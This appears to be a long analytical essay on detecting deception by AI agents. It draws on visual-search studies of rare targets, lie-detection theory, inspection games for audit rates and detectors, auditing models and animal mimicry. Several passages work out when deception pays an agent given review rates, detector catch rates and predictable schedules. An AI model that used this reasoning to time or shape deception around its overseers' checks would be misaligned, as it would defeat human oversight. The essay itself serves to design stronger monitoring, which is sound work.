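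Reviewing a transcript involves both search and categorization. A reviewer has to find a single false sentence in a long session and also decide whether a vague summary counts as deceptive. When deception is rare, the same reviewer could miss clear lies by stopping the search too early and become harsher about borderline wording.

Reviewers rarely learn the truth about the cases they dismiss. If a colleague checks only the cases a reviewer reports, the reviewer hears about false alarms but never about misses, and would probably become more reluctant to report. Reviewers who train on a balanced set of examples and then work on real traffic without feedback are in much the same position as Levari's participants, and may start to count more kinds of cases as deceptive.

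A real drop in deception could go unnoticed if reviewers label more honest sessions deceptive as deception becomes rarer. Suppose deceptive sessions fall from 100 in 10,000 to 10, while the number of borderline honest sessions that reviewers label deceptive rises from 10 to 100. If reviewers also catch every deceptive session, they will report 110 both before and after. A company could check for this by returning old transcripts to the queue without telling reviewers and seeing whether they give the same verdicts.

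Strictness would do the most damage where deception is rarest. In the earlier example of a team with 500 daily reviews, 52% of the sessions flagged by both checks were deceptive, close to the base rate at which the experiments found few misses. Only 0.25% of the near misses were deceptive. If reviewers caught 27% of these deceptive near misses, as the players did with the rarest items, the company would estimate about 7 a day instead of 25 and would overestimate how well its detector works.

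### Planted cases and bursts

A company can make deception seem more common to reviewers by planting known cases among the real ones. Airports already do this with weapons. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe X-ray machines that add artificial threats during routine screening and display a message if the screener misses one.

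Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting extra targets helps people find rare ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real displays, 10% of which had a target. Mixed in were 50 displays with planted targets, each followed by feedback, which raised the overall share of displays with a target to 25%. The students found more of the real targets, with no significant increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking and two kinds of target, planting raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

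Planting targets helped mainly by changing where people looked first. In an experiment with Ts and Os, planting helped most when every planted target was the same kind as the real one, and it didn't help people find a kind that was never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often, but didn't inspect more shapes in total. Planting false test reports might therefore not help reviewers notice a concealed change to a monitoring system.

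Chen and Howe compared planting with double reading, in which two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. In the planting condition, only one person first examined each real image, and the time saved was spent on images with planted targets. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, the targets were blurry discs representing tumours. Planting probably increased the number of targets people found, but it almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They had only seven pairs of initial readers, all without medical training, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

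The 500 highest-scoring alarms in the earlier example include 51 deceptive sessions and 449 honest ones. If planting raised false accusations from 7% to 20% of the honest sessions, reviewers would wrongly accuse about 90 a day instead of about 31. If they had been missing 30% of the deceptive sessions, planting could help them catch at most 15 more a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to an accused session.

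The two studies probably got different results because they used different targets. A T is easy to confirm once someone has looked at it, while a blurry disc can remain doubtful. Some deception is as easy to confirm as the T, such as a claim that tests passed when the log shows that they failed. Deciding whether an omission would mislead a reasonable user is more like judging the disc, and I would expect planting to cause more false alarms there.

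Bursts of frequent targets work similarly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study, only bursts with feedback helped. As Chen and Howe describe it, people screened 1,000 images, 2% of which had targets, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images, half of which had targets. They missed no more targets at 2% than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of specialists who screen cells for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The benefit fades within a few dozen cases, so bursts have to be frequent. In the study Chen and Howe describe, they made up 400 of 1,400 images, or 29%.

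A company might get part of the benefit without planting anything. If it shuffles all 500 daily reviews from the earlier example into one queue and hides which sessions raised an alarm, about 11% of the queue will be deceptive. Reviewers would then examine the random sample with the same expectations as the alarms. But Becker's results suggest that this may only make reviewers better at spotting the kinds of deception that the detector already catches.

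Planted cases also measure what share of cases reviewers miss, which the company needs to know to correct its estimates. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted cases, their true-positive rate on cases of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%. Their rate on real cases will be lower if the planted ones are easier to recognise.

### Changed feedback and second readers

Kunar and colleagues had students without medical training look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, they gave some students false feedback, telling them that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing around 40%. These students went on to miss fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without didn't change. In a second experiment, false feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms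 without reducing misses.

An employer would struggle to keep up such a deception for long, and reviewers who discovered it would have little reason to trust later feedback. An honest alternative is to explain why the work matters. People missed fewer cancers when Kunar and colleagues stressed the task's medical importance.

Accurate feedback on every case doesn't solve the problem either. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake identity documents, found that when fakes were rare, this feedback shifted people's criterion, or how readily they called a document fake. It is also impractical, because a company that knew the right answer to every case wouldn't need reviewers. Giving feedback only on planted cases avoids both problems, because the company already knows the answers and the planted cases keep targets from seeming rare.

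The evidence on double reading is mixed, and researchers disagree about what one of the studies found. Kunar and colleagues cite Wolfe's 2007 experiments as evidence that a second reader helps, while Becker and colleagues, and Chen and Howe, cite them as evidence that it doesn't. A second reader adds little if both readers tend to miss the same cases, as with chained automatic checks, but still halves the number of sessions the team can cover.

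Changing the question has also had limited success. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people pointed to the item that most resembled the target. The effect returned in a follow-up where people then had to decide whether that item was a target. Asking reviewers to mark the most doubtful claim in every transcript might stop them from giving up early, but someone would still have to judge the claim.

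### The default to belief

Research on lie detection offers another reason to expect misses. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Without that suspicion, people correctly believe honest messages but also fall for lies, Levine writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021). The habit is usually sensible because most communication is honest.

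The Park-Levine model shows how the share of lies determines overall accuracy. In the symbols used for detectors, where *t* is the share of lies that people recognise and *f* is the share of honest statements they take for lies,

accuracy = *pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

Overall accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths, weighted by how common each is. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* reports that people in lie-detection research average 54% accuracy overall and below 50% on lies. Suppose people recognise 47% of lies and 61% of honest statements. The table compares them with someone who believes everything.

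| Share of lies | Accuracy of a typical judge | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 59.6% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 60.9% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61.0% | 99.99% |

With these figures, believing every statement is the more accurate policy whenever fewer than about 45% of statements are lies, but it catches no lies. A company that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy would then give its highest rating to someone who approved every transcript without reading it. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* therefore recommends reporting accuracy on lies and on truths separately.

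The model can predict accuracy at a new base rate only if *t* and *f* stay constant, and the low-prevalence effect suggests they may not. If reviewers require stronger evidence to report a lie as lies become rarer, their overall accuracy will rise faster than the model predicts, but they will catch a smaller share of the lies.

The main criticism of truth-default theory concerns why people believe others. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival account, the adaptive lie detector, in which people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess based on most communication being honest. If so, belief should change with the expected share of lies, and telling reviewers the true base rate of their queue could change their verdicts. On Levine's view, their verdicts would change only if something made them suspicious. *How Information on a Motive to Lie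 Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* found that a suspected motive to lie does reduce belief, but either account could explain that.

General distrust may not help reviewers catch lies. Stel and van Dijk report that people in an experiment judged both lies and truths less accurately after the researchers made them distrustful. They attribute this partly to people thinking consciously about false signs of lying. Levine doubts this explanation because most supposed signs of lying are uninformative rather than misleading.

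Transcript reviewers differ from the people in most of these experiments in two ways. Their job is to look for deception, so they may not start by believing the agent, unlike a customer who reads its progress report. They can also often compare a claim with the record of what the agent did. Levine argues that careful thought improves accuracy when the content of a message provides real evidence. This is a reason to give reviewers the full log and ask them to check specific claims against it.

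## How audits and deception set each other's level

Oversight and the base rate of deception, *p*, affect each other. A company that finds little deception is tempted to check less, and less checking makes deception safer for the deceiver.

Game theorists study this loop with inspection games. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines these as games in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps to agreed rules. That party may gain by breaking the rules, and the inspector has the resources for only partial checks. The inspector might be the International Atomic Energy Agency, checking that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, or a ticket inspector on a train. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from quality control, where faults happen by chance and no one is trying to hide them.

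### Payoffs and equilibrium

Suppose an agent can either deceive or be honest, and a company can either review the case or not. Successful deception gains the agent *g*. If a review catches the agent, the agent loses that gain and suffers a penalty *F*. A review costs *c* and always reveals whether the agent deceived. Undetected deception costs the company *B*, and a review prevents all of that harm.

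| | Company reviews | Company doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deceives | Agent −*F*, company −*c* | Agent *g*, company −*B* |
| Agent is honest | Agent 0, company −*c* | Agent 0, company 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the company reviews everything, the agent stays honest and the reviews waste money. If the company then stops reviewing, the agent starts to deceive, and the company has a reason to review again. The game's only equilibrium is mixed, with the company reviewing some of the time and the agent deceiving some of the time, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

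If the company reviews a share *r* of cases, deception gains the agent *g* with probability 1 − *r* and costs it *F* with probability *r*. The two balance when

*r* = *g* / (*g* + *F*)

The company's review prevents an expected loss of *pB* and costs *c*, so the company is indifferent when

*p* = *c* / *B*

If *g* is 1, *F* is 4, *c* is 1 and *B* is 101, the company reviews 20% of cases, and 1 case in 101 is deceptive. If it reviewed fewer, deception would be worthwhile and become more common. If deception were more common, the company would gain from reviewing more cases. Here *p* can also be the share of deceivers among many agents who each behave consistently, so neither side has to choose at random.

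The company does badly in this equilibrium. Its expected cost is *c* per case, exactly what it would pay to review every case.

### Why a higher penalty may not reduce deception

The agent's payoffs determine how often the company reviews, and the company's payoffs determine how often the agent deceives. Raising the penalty *F* from 4 to 9 makes deception less attractive at first, but the company responds by cutting its review rate from 20% to 10%, and deception returns to its old level of 1 case in 101. To reduce deception in this model, the company has to make reviews cheaper or value catches more highly.

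The political scientist George Tsebelis applied this reasoning to crime and policing in a series of articles beginning in 1989. He argued that analysts who expect higher penalties to reduce crime treat police behavior as fixed, when the police respond too. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his general critique of such analyses had held up after many commentaries. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, got the same result from two more complicated games, one with incomplete information on both sides and another with more than two strategies.

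Experiments give the theory less support. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested it in the laboratory and concluded that punishment does deter, because people think only a few steps ahead about what their opponents will do. An inspector who doesn't anticipate the effect of a higher penalty won't cut inspections enough to cancel that effect. However, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) notes that many field studies failed to find less crime where penalties were higher, which could be because inspectors responded by inspecting less.

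The result also depends on the company being able to review any number of cases at a constant cost per review. If its budget is too small, penalties matter a great deal. Suppose it can review at most 10% of cases. With *F* at 4, deceiving is always the better choice, so every agent with an opportunity will deceive. Raising *F* above 9 would deter them with the same 10% of cases reviewed.

Penalties also matter if each additional review costs the company more than the last, for example because it has to pay overtime. Suppose the last review costs 1 when the company reviews 20% of cases and 0.5 when it reviews 10%. Raising *F* from 4 to 9 lowers the review rate from 20% to 10%. This halves the cost of the last review, and deception also falls by half, to about 1 case in 200. Tsebelis's conclusion is therefore best read as a warning that inspectors may offset a higher penalty by reviewing less.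 How much they offset it depends on their budgets and how they respond.

Paying inspectors more for each catch also works indirectly. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, explains that when both sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives change only the other's behaviour. In the worked example, doubling *B* would halve the deception but leave the review rate at 20%, so a manager who looked only at the number of reviews would conclude that the bonus had failed.

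### What a better detector changes

Now suppose that the company has a detector and reviews only alarms. It is indifferent about reviewing an alarm when precision equals *c*/*B*. Writing precision in terms of *p*, *t* and *f* and rearranging gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*c* / (*B* − *c*)) × (*f* / *t*)

The agent is indifferent between deceiving and being honest when its total chance of getting caught is *g*/(*g* + *F*), where *g* is its gain from undetected deception and *F* is its loss if caught. Deception raises an alarm with probability *t*, so the company must review a share *g*/((*g* + *F*)*t*) of the alarms to keep the agent indifferent. For example, if the required chance of getting caught is 20% and *t* is 80%, the company must review a quarter of the alarms.

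The table compares three equilibria with the same payoffs as before. Both detectors have a true-positive rate of 80%.

| | No detector | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of deception | 1 in 101 | about 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 80,000 |
| Deceptive cases per million | 9,901 | 125 | 12.5 |
| Reviews per million cases | 200,000 | 2,525 | 252 |
| Deceptive cases caught per million | 1,980 | 25 | 2.5 |
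| Share of reviews that find deception | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Share of deception caught | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Cutting false positives tenfold doesn't change the precision of the alarms here, because deception also becomes ten times rarer. With a fixed base rate, the alarms would become much more precise. A company that judged its new detector by precision, or by the share of deception caught, would see no improvement, and the number of catches would fall from 25 per million to 2.5. The benefit appears only in the amount of deception, which the company can't observe directly.

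*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) derives this equilibrium for companies that use intrusion detectors against hackers. It divides a detector's value into the gain from aiming investigations better while hackers behave as before, which is always positive, and the effect of hackers changing their behaviour, which can be positive or negative. An earlier analysis, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, attributes a detector's positive value to deterrence rather than to better detection. As the table shows, the company is indifferent about reviewing its alarms, so it does no better than if it reviewed none and bore the losses from all the deception. The detector therefore saves it money only by making deception rarer.

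These results come from a theoretical model that relies on strong assumptions. The agent must know roughly how good the detector is and how often the company follows up on its alarms. It must also respond to the risk of being caught. It needn't calculate anything, since training that rewards successful deception and penalises failed attempts could have a similar effect. Whether AI models do respond to audit risk is an empirical question. Both sides also need time to adjust, which they may not get if the company replaces its models every few months.

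The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognize every deceptive case they look at. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models investigators who miss some of the intrusions they examine. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the deceptive cases they review, as Wolfe's baggage screeners did when 1% of images had a target. In this equilibrium, the share of reviewed alarms that are deceptive is also almost exactly 1%. With the weaker detector, the company then has to review 36% of alarms instead of 25%, and deception rises from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 5,600.

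The same model can also describe a case where most users are honest whatever the incentives. Suppose only 1 case in 1,000 involves an agent that would ever deceive. Without a detector, deception can never reach the rate of 1 in 101 at which random reviews are worthwhile, so the company reviews nothing and all of these agents deceive. The detector with *f* at 1% makes reviews worthwhile at a much lower base rate, and deception falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8,000. A low base rate could therefore mean either that oversight is working or that there is no oversight and few agents want to deceive.

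### The minimum catch rate

The company can't review more than all of its alarms. If the detector's true-positive rate is *t*, the agent's chance of getting caught is at most *t*, so reviews of alarms can deter deception only if

*t* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*)

In the worked example, the minimum audit rate is 20%. It rises to 50% if the penalty equals the gain, and falls to 1% if the penalty is 99 times the gain. If reviewers miss 30% of the deceptive cases they review, the 20% minimum rises to 29%.

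Below the minimum, deception pays even when the company reviews every alarm. It then spreads until reviewing cases without an alarm becomes worthwhile, which happens when

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*c* / (*B* − *c*)) × ((1 − *f*) / (1 − *t*))

Any useful detector has a *t* higher than its *f*, so the last fraction is greater than 1, and there is more deception than with no detector. Deception rises because a case without an alarm looks safer than an average case did before, so the company is slower to check it. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu find that a detector in this range leaves the company worse off than having none.

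A company can fall below the minimum catch rate by following the cost rule. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the best threshold for a base rate of 1 in 100,000 catches 21.1% of deception, barely above the minimum of 20%. If oversight then reduces deception to 1 in a million and the company resets its threshold for the new rate, the detector catches only 5.8%. Deception becomes worthwhile again and rises until about 1.05% of cases are deceptive, slightly more than the 0.99% without a detector. To stop it rising further, the company has to review every alarm and 15% of all other cases. If it can't carry out 150,000 random reviews per million cases, only a shortage of agents willing to deceive limits deception in the model.

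This happens sooner with a smaller penalty. If *F* equals *g*, the threshold for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is already too strict, because it catches 48.6%, which is below the 50% minimum.

The cost rule goes wrong here because it treats *p* as fixed. *Configuration of Detection Software* calls this the decision-theory approach and contrasts it with game theory, which accounts for the deceiver's response. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that game theory usually leads to lower costs, because companies that rely on an estimated attack rate often make their detectors too strict or too lenient. But they acknowledge that game theory requires the attacker's gains and losses, which are harder to estimate than the attack rate. They also acknowledge that decision theory can do as well or better when the two approaches recommend similar settings.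 *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* argues that decision analysis can also handle many strategic situations. For example, an analyst could replace the single estimate of *p* with a forecast of how deception will change with the threshold.

A stricter threshold can mean less deception in equilibrium, because *f*/*t* falls as the threshold rises. Deception is lowest when the catch rate is exactly the minimum needed for deterrence. In the example, that minimum is 20%, which gives a base rate of about 1 in 330,000, provided the company reviews every alarm. If the catch rate slips even slightly below 20%, deception jumps to about 1.2%. A threshold that catches 40% leaves more deception in equilibrium, about 1 in 70,000, but the catch rate could then fall by almost half before deterrence failed. Since developers know their catch rates so imprecisely, this safer threshold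 is probably worth the extra deception.

An average catch rate can also mislead, because the agent may be able to choose how to deceive. If a detector catches 80% of false test reports but only 7% of misleading omissions, and both benefit the agent equally, it deters the false reports but leaves the omissions worthwhile. The lie detectors Hopkins and colleagues trained would have had a similar problem with unfamiliar types of lie. The minimum catch rate has to hold for each kind of deception the agent could use.

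Deterrence is another reason to choose carefully which sessions to review when only a few can be. If the company with 500 reviews for a million daily sessions chose sessions at random, the penalty for deception would have to be 1,999 times the gain to deter anyone. If it reviewed its 500 highest-scoring alarms instead, a penalty about equal to the gain would be enough.

### When the auditor has an AI tool

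In these games, each case gets either a full review or none. Real auditors can also vary their effort on each case, which changes what a detector achieves.

*Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025) models a manager who may commit fraud and an auditor who chooses how much effort to spend looking for it. Some firms have strong internal controls, which make fraud harder to commit, and others have weak ones. The manager knows which kind the firm has, but the auditor doesn't. An AI tool checks the accounts for anomalies and classifies the controls as strong or weak, sometimes wrongly. The auditor then works harder on firms whose controls the tool classifies as weak.

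The tool reduces fraud, and it reduces the auditor's average effort. Because of the lower effort, a fraud that does occur is more likely to escape. These effects cancel out exactly, so the overall probability that a firm commits fraud and gets away with it stays the same. (The abstract describes the constant as the chance of detecting actual fraud, but the paper's Proposition 2 shows that this chance falls.)

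The reason lies in how the auditor chooses effort. With effort *a*, a fraud escapes with probability e^(−*ba*), where *b* measures how productive effort is. Each unit of effort costs *k*, and a missed fraud costs the auditor *L*, mainly through lost reputation. A little more effort reduces the expected loss by *bL* times the chance of an undetected fraud. The auditor stops when this saving equals *k*, which means that

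chance of an undetected fraud = *k* / (*bL*)

This formula doesn't include the tool. The auditor uses the tool to decide where to work, but still stops at the same level of risk.

The following figures apply the paper's formulas to illustrative payoffs. The manager's gain, the manager's penalty and the auditor's loss are all 10, effort costs 0.5 per unit, and *b* is 1. Strong controls exist in 80% of firms and add 3.6 to the cost of fraud. The tool classifies 70% of firms of each kind correctly.

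| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that commit fraud | 10% | 9.0% |
| Average audit effort | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Frauds that escape detection | 50% | 55% |
| Firms with an undetected fraud | 5% | 5% |

The tool saves the auditor about a quarter of the work and prevents a tenth of the frauds, but someone who relies on a clean audit opinion is hardly any safer. This result is less hopeful than that of the simple inspection game, where a better detector also reduces undetected deception. The models differ in how they treat cases that look harmless. In the simple game, the company doesn't review those cases, so it has no effort to cut there. In the audit model, the auditor spends some effort on every firm, but less on those the tool classifies as strong. An AI company that reads a few random transcripts closely and relies on a detector for the rest falls between the two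 models.

Keeping undetected fraud low in the audit model requires making audit effort cheaper or more productive, or increasing the auditor's loss from a missed fraud. A regulator could increase that loss by holding auditors liable.

Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger also let the auditor adjust the tool so that it identifies weak controls more reliably but misclassifies strong ones more often, or the reverse. The setting that minimises fraud isn't always the one that minimises the auditor's costs. In their numerical example, the auditor's preferred setting reduces effort costs by about 3% and raises fraud only from 33.9% to 34.0%. They suggest that regulators could require auditors to disclose how they configure such tools, but doubt that outsiders would know enough about a firm to judge the configuration. The model also leaves out the risk that the client will tamper with the data the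 tool examines, which matters for audits of AI developers.

### An inspector who commits in advance

An inspector who can announce a review rate and stick to it does much better than the inspector described so far, who checks only when checking seems worthwhile. In the example without a detector, the company could commit to reviewing 21% of cases instead of 20%. Deception would then bring the agent an expected 0.79 in gains and 0.84 in penalties, so the agent would stay honest.

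The review rate has hardly changed, but deception falls from 1 case in 101 to almost none. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) proves a similar result for inspectors who have a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If an inspector commits to the same random schedule they would use without commitment, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) consider it a natural fit for inspections because the inspector can announce a strategy in advance. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, it also works when inspections can produce false alarms.

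Commitment also saves the company money. Per million cases, it pays 210,000 for reviews, compared with a total cost of 1,000,000 in the equilibrium without commitment. With the detector that has a 1% false-positive rate, it can commit to reviewing 26% of alarms, which costs about 2,600, compared with 12,600 without commitment.

But none of those 2,600 reviews will find any deception. Their precision is therefore zero, and under the cost rule the company should stop paying for them. If it stops and the agents notice, deception becomes profitable again. The results can't show whether the reviews are necessary, because finding no deception could mean that the reviews deter it, that no agent wanted to deceive, or that the detector misses the deception that occurs.

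Planted cases can test whether the detector and the reviewers still catch deception. To find out whether reviews deter it, the company has to vary the risk of being caught. For example, it could announce a lower review rate for a randomly chosen group of agents, then examine that group's work closely. The lower rate may cause some deception, which the company would have to accept in order to measure the effect.

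A penalty that is higher than necessary also becomes useful once the inspector can commit to an audit rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, AAAI 2026) studies an authority that pays people according to what they report about themselves. Its example is a US benefits programme for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The authority commits to an audit rate for each kind of report, and applicants then decide whether to lie. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help the authority. If the penalty doubles, the authority can halve the audit rate and save on audits without changing anyone's incentives. Tsebelis's inspectors also inspect less when the penalty rises, but in his game violations continue at the old rate.

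The paper also shows that a tiny change in the audit rate can greatly change the authority's payoff. In one example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who wrongly claims the larger payment loses 4 if audited. If the authority audits more than a quarter of the larger claims, everyone tells the truth, and its payoff approaches 1.875 as the audit rate falls toward a quarter. At exactly a quarter, applicants who qualify for the smaller payment do equally well by lying or telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that applicants then do whatever is worst for the authority, which leaves it with 0.25. There is no best audit rate, because the authority could always improve on a rate above a quarter by lowering it slightly.

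A fixed audit budget produces a similar threshold, so honesty doesn't rise in proportion to the budget. In this example, if the authority can afford to audit at most a quarter of all applicants, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone claims the larger payment.

Das and colleagues report that in their simulations, the authority sometimes does better to tolerate false claims than to deter them all. This happens, for instance, when most applicants really do qualify for the highest payment, because the authority would have to audit a great many honest people to deter a few liars. Tolerating deception can also be the better policy when it is rare. In the example without a detector, a commitment to review 20% of cases is worthwhile only if at least 1 case in about 500 would otherwise be deceptive. With the 1% detector, the threshold is about 1 in 40,000. Better detectors therefore make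 it worthwhile to deter deception that would have been rare anyway.

These results assume that an audit always reveals a lie. Das and colleagues leave audits that make mistakes to future work.

### What makes a commitment credible

An announced review rate deters only agents who believe the company will stick to it. If they expect the company to lose interest after a quiet year, they will behave as they would without a commitment. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, call this the tension between trust and oversight, and illustrate it with Boeing's 737 MAX. In the early 2000s the US aviation regulator, the FAA, began to let manufacturers certify more of their own work to save money. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on inadequate FAA oversight.

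Wagner and Knoepfle study an inspector who can't make binding promises but deals with the same party for a long time. In their model, the inspector can get full effort and honest reports of any lapses by keeping a reputation for vigilance. The inspected party expects future inspections as long as past ones happened on schedule. If the inspector skips one, the party concludes that oversight has ended and stops making an effort, which gives the inspector a reason to keep inspecting.

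The inspections in this arrangement are completely predictable. Random inspections would be cheaper if the inspector could commit to them, but without commitment they are too easy to neglect. If no inspector arrives in March, the inspected party can't tell whether March wasn't chosen or the inspector has given up, whereas it would notice if the inspector missed a scheduled visit.

Predictable inspections work in this model because the effects of poor effort last. A firm that neglects its safety procedures for months can't restore them the night before an inspection. Some deception also leaves lasting traces. A developer that keeps false safety records may have trouble correcting them all before an annual audit, so a fixed date could still deter it. But an agent that knew the company would review only Tuesday's sessions could safely deceive on Wednesday. The company therefore has to select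 individual sessions at random, so it needs another way to make its promise believable.

Wagner and Knoepfle describe two arrangements that inspectors use in practice. One is to separate planning from execution, so that the people who decide how many inspections to make aren't the ones who would save effort by skipping them. The other is to select cases by random sampling and keep records that anyone can check. An AI company could publish its sampling rule, the number of reviews it carried out and a way for an outside auditor to confirm that it followed the rule. It wouldn't have to reveal which sessions it had selected until the reviews were complete.

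Paying reviewers in advance also helps. If the company has already hired them for the year, skipping a review saves it almost nothing, so it won't be tempted to skip reviews again until it sets the next budget. A multi-year contract postpones that decision, and a legal duty to audit removes it.

Planted cases can give reviewers a reason to keep looking. Suppose their employer rewards them for each deceptive case they find, and the reward is worth 101 times the effort of a careful review. When real deception has almost disappeared, the expected reward for a careful review is worth less than the effort. If the company plants 1 deceptive case in every 50 and gives the same reward for finding it, the expected reward is worth about twice the effort, even if no agent ever deceives again.

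## What animal mimicry shows about rare deception

Biologists have studied how wild animals respond as deception becomes rarer or more common, in one case over 27 years. Much of their evidence comes from Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species gains protection from predators by resembling a dangerous one. The English naturalist Henry Walter Bates proposed the idea in 1862. In the south-eastern United States, the harmless scarlet kingsnake mimics the venomous eastern coral snake, which has similar red, yellow and black rings.

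Biologists describe mimicry as deception, but they use the word more broadly than it is used for AI systems. They count a kingsnake's rings as deceptive because the rings mislead predators to the snake's benefit, even though the snake has no information that would let it do otherwise.

### When a predator should attack

Suppose a predator gains *b* by eating a mimic, loses *k* by attacking the dangerous species, and gains nothing by leaving a ringed snake alone. If a share *p* of ringed snakes are mimics, an attack is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average. The predator should attack when

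*p* > *k* / (*b* + *k*)

This has the same form as the threshold *c*/*B* for reviewing suspicious cases, where *c* is the loss and *B* − *c* is the gain.

Few mimics are exact, and a predator can use any difference it notices. The likelihood ratio of a snake's appearance is how many times more common that appearance is among mimics than among the dangerous species. The predator should attack when

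likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*k*/*b*)

An exact mimic has a ratio of 1. The table shows the share of mimics at which an exact mimic and a crude mimic with a ratio of 20 each lose their protection.

| Loss from attacking the dangerous species (*k*/*b*) | Exact mimic | Crude mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to one meal | 50% | 4.8% |
| 9 meals | 90% | 31% |
| 99 meals | 99% | 83% |

The first prediction is that mimics lose their protection as they spread. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* explains that it can stop mimics from replacing the other forms of their species, because the mimics' advantage may disappear while those forms are still common. The inspection game reaches its mixed equilibrium in a similar way.

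The second prediction is that a more dangerous species protects more mimics, including cruder ones. Coral snakes seem to fit, since their bite can kill a predator and, according to PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It's Venomous*, more than 200 other kinds of snake share their colours.

### Plasticine snakes

David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested the first prediction in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2001. They put out plasticine snakes in groups of three, one with a kingsnake's rings, one with the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one plain brown. They included the striped snakes to test whether predators simply avoid bright colours. The University of Texas at Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) reports about 1,200 replicas at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas. Coral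 snakes lived at 22 of the sites.

If predators had chosen at random, a third of their attacks would have been on ringed replicas. Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, reports that in Arizona the share was about 13% where coral snakes lived and 50% where they didn't. For the Carolinas, Wong quotes Pfennig's figures of about 6% and 50% in *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*, though Endeavors gives the second as 65%. In both regions, the share was below a third where coral snakes lived and above it where they didn't. This suggests that rings are a disadvantage where coral snakes are absent, probably because they make a snake easier to see. Attacks on ringed replicas rose gradually with altitude and latitude as coral snakes became rarer, and in Arizona the difference appeared between sites only about three miles apart.

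*Mimicry on the edge* (Harper and Pfennig, 2007) examines how good a mimic has to be. It compares Florida, where coral snakes are common, with southern North Carolina, at the edge of their range. Museum and published records contained on average 2.61 coral snakes for each kingsnake, their mimic, in Florida counties and 0.43 in North Carolina. These ratios are only a rough guide to those in the wild, but if they are about right, a predator in North Carolina needs about a sixth as much evidence that a snake is a kingsnake, measured by the likelihood ratio, to justify an attack as one in Florida does.

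The real kingsnakes matched this prediction. Those from North Carolina had about the same proportions of red and black as coral snakes, while those from Florida differed from coral snakes and varied more among themselves. Harper and Pfennig then put out 300 replicas in each state, divided equally among good mimics, poor mimics and plain brown snakes. In North Carolina, good mimics received an average of 12.5% of the attacks at each site, poor mimics 40.6% and brown snakes 46.9%. Only the good mimics were attacked significantly less often than expected by chance.

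The Florida half of the experiment is much weaker. Predators attacked only nine replicas there, at four of the ten sites. Good and poor mimics each received half of the attacks, which fits the prediction that both do equally well. But the brown snakes received none, and predators that avoided anything resembling a coral snake should have attacked those most. With only nine attacks, this could easily be chance. The North Carolina result is good evidence that crude mimics fail where the dangerous species is rare, but the experiment doesn't establish that they succeed where it is common.

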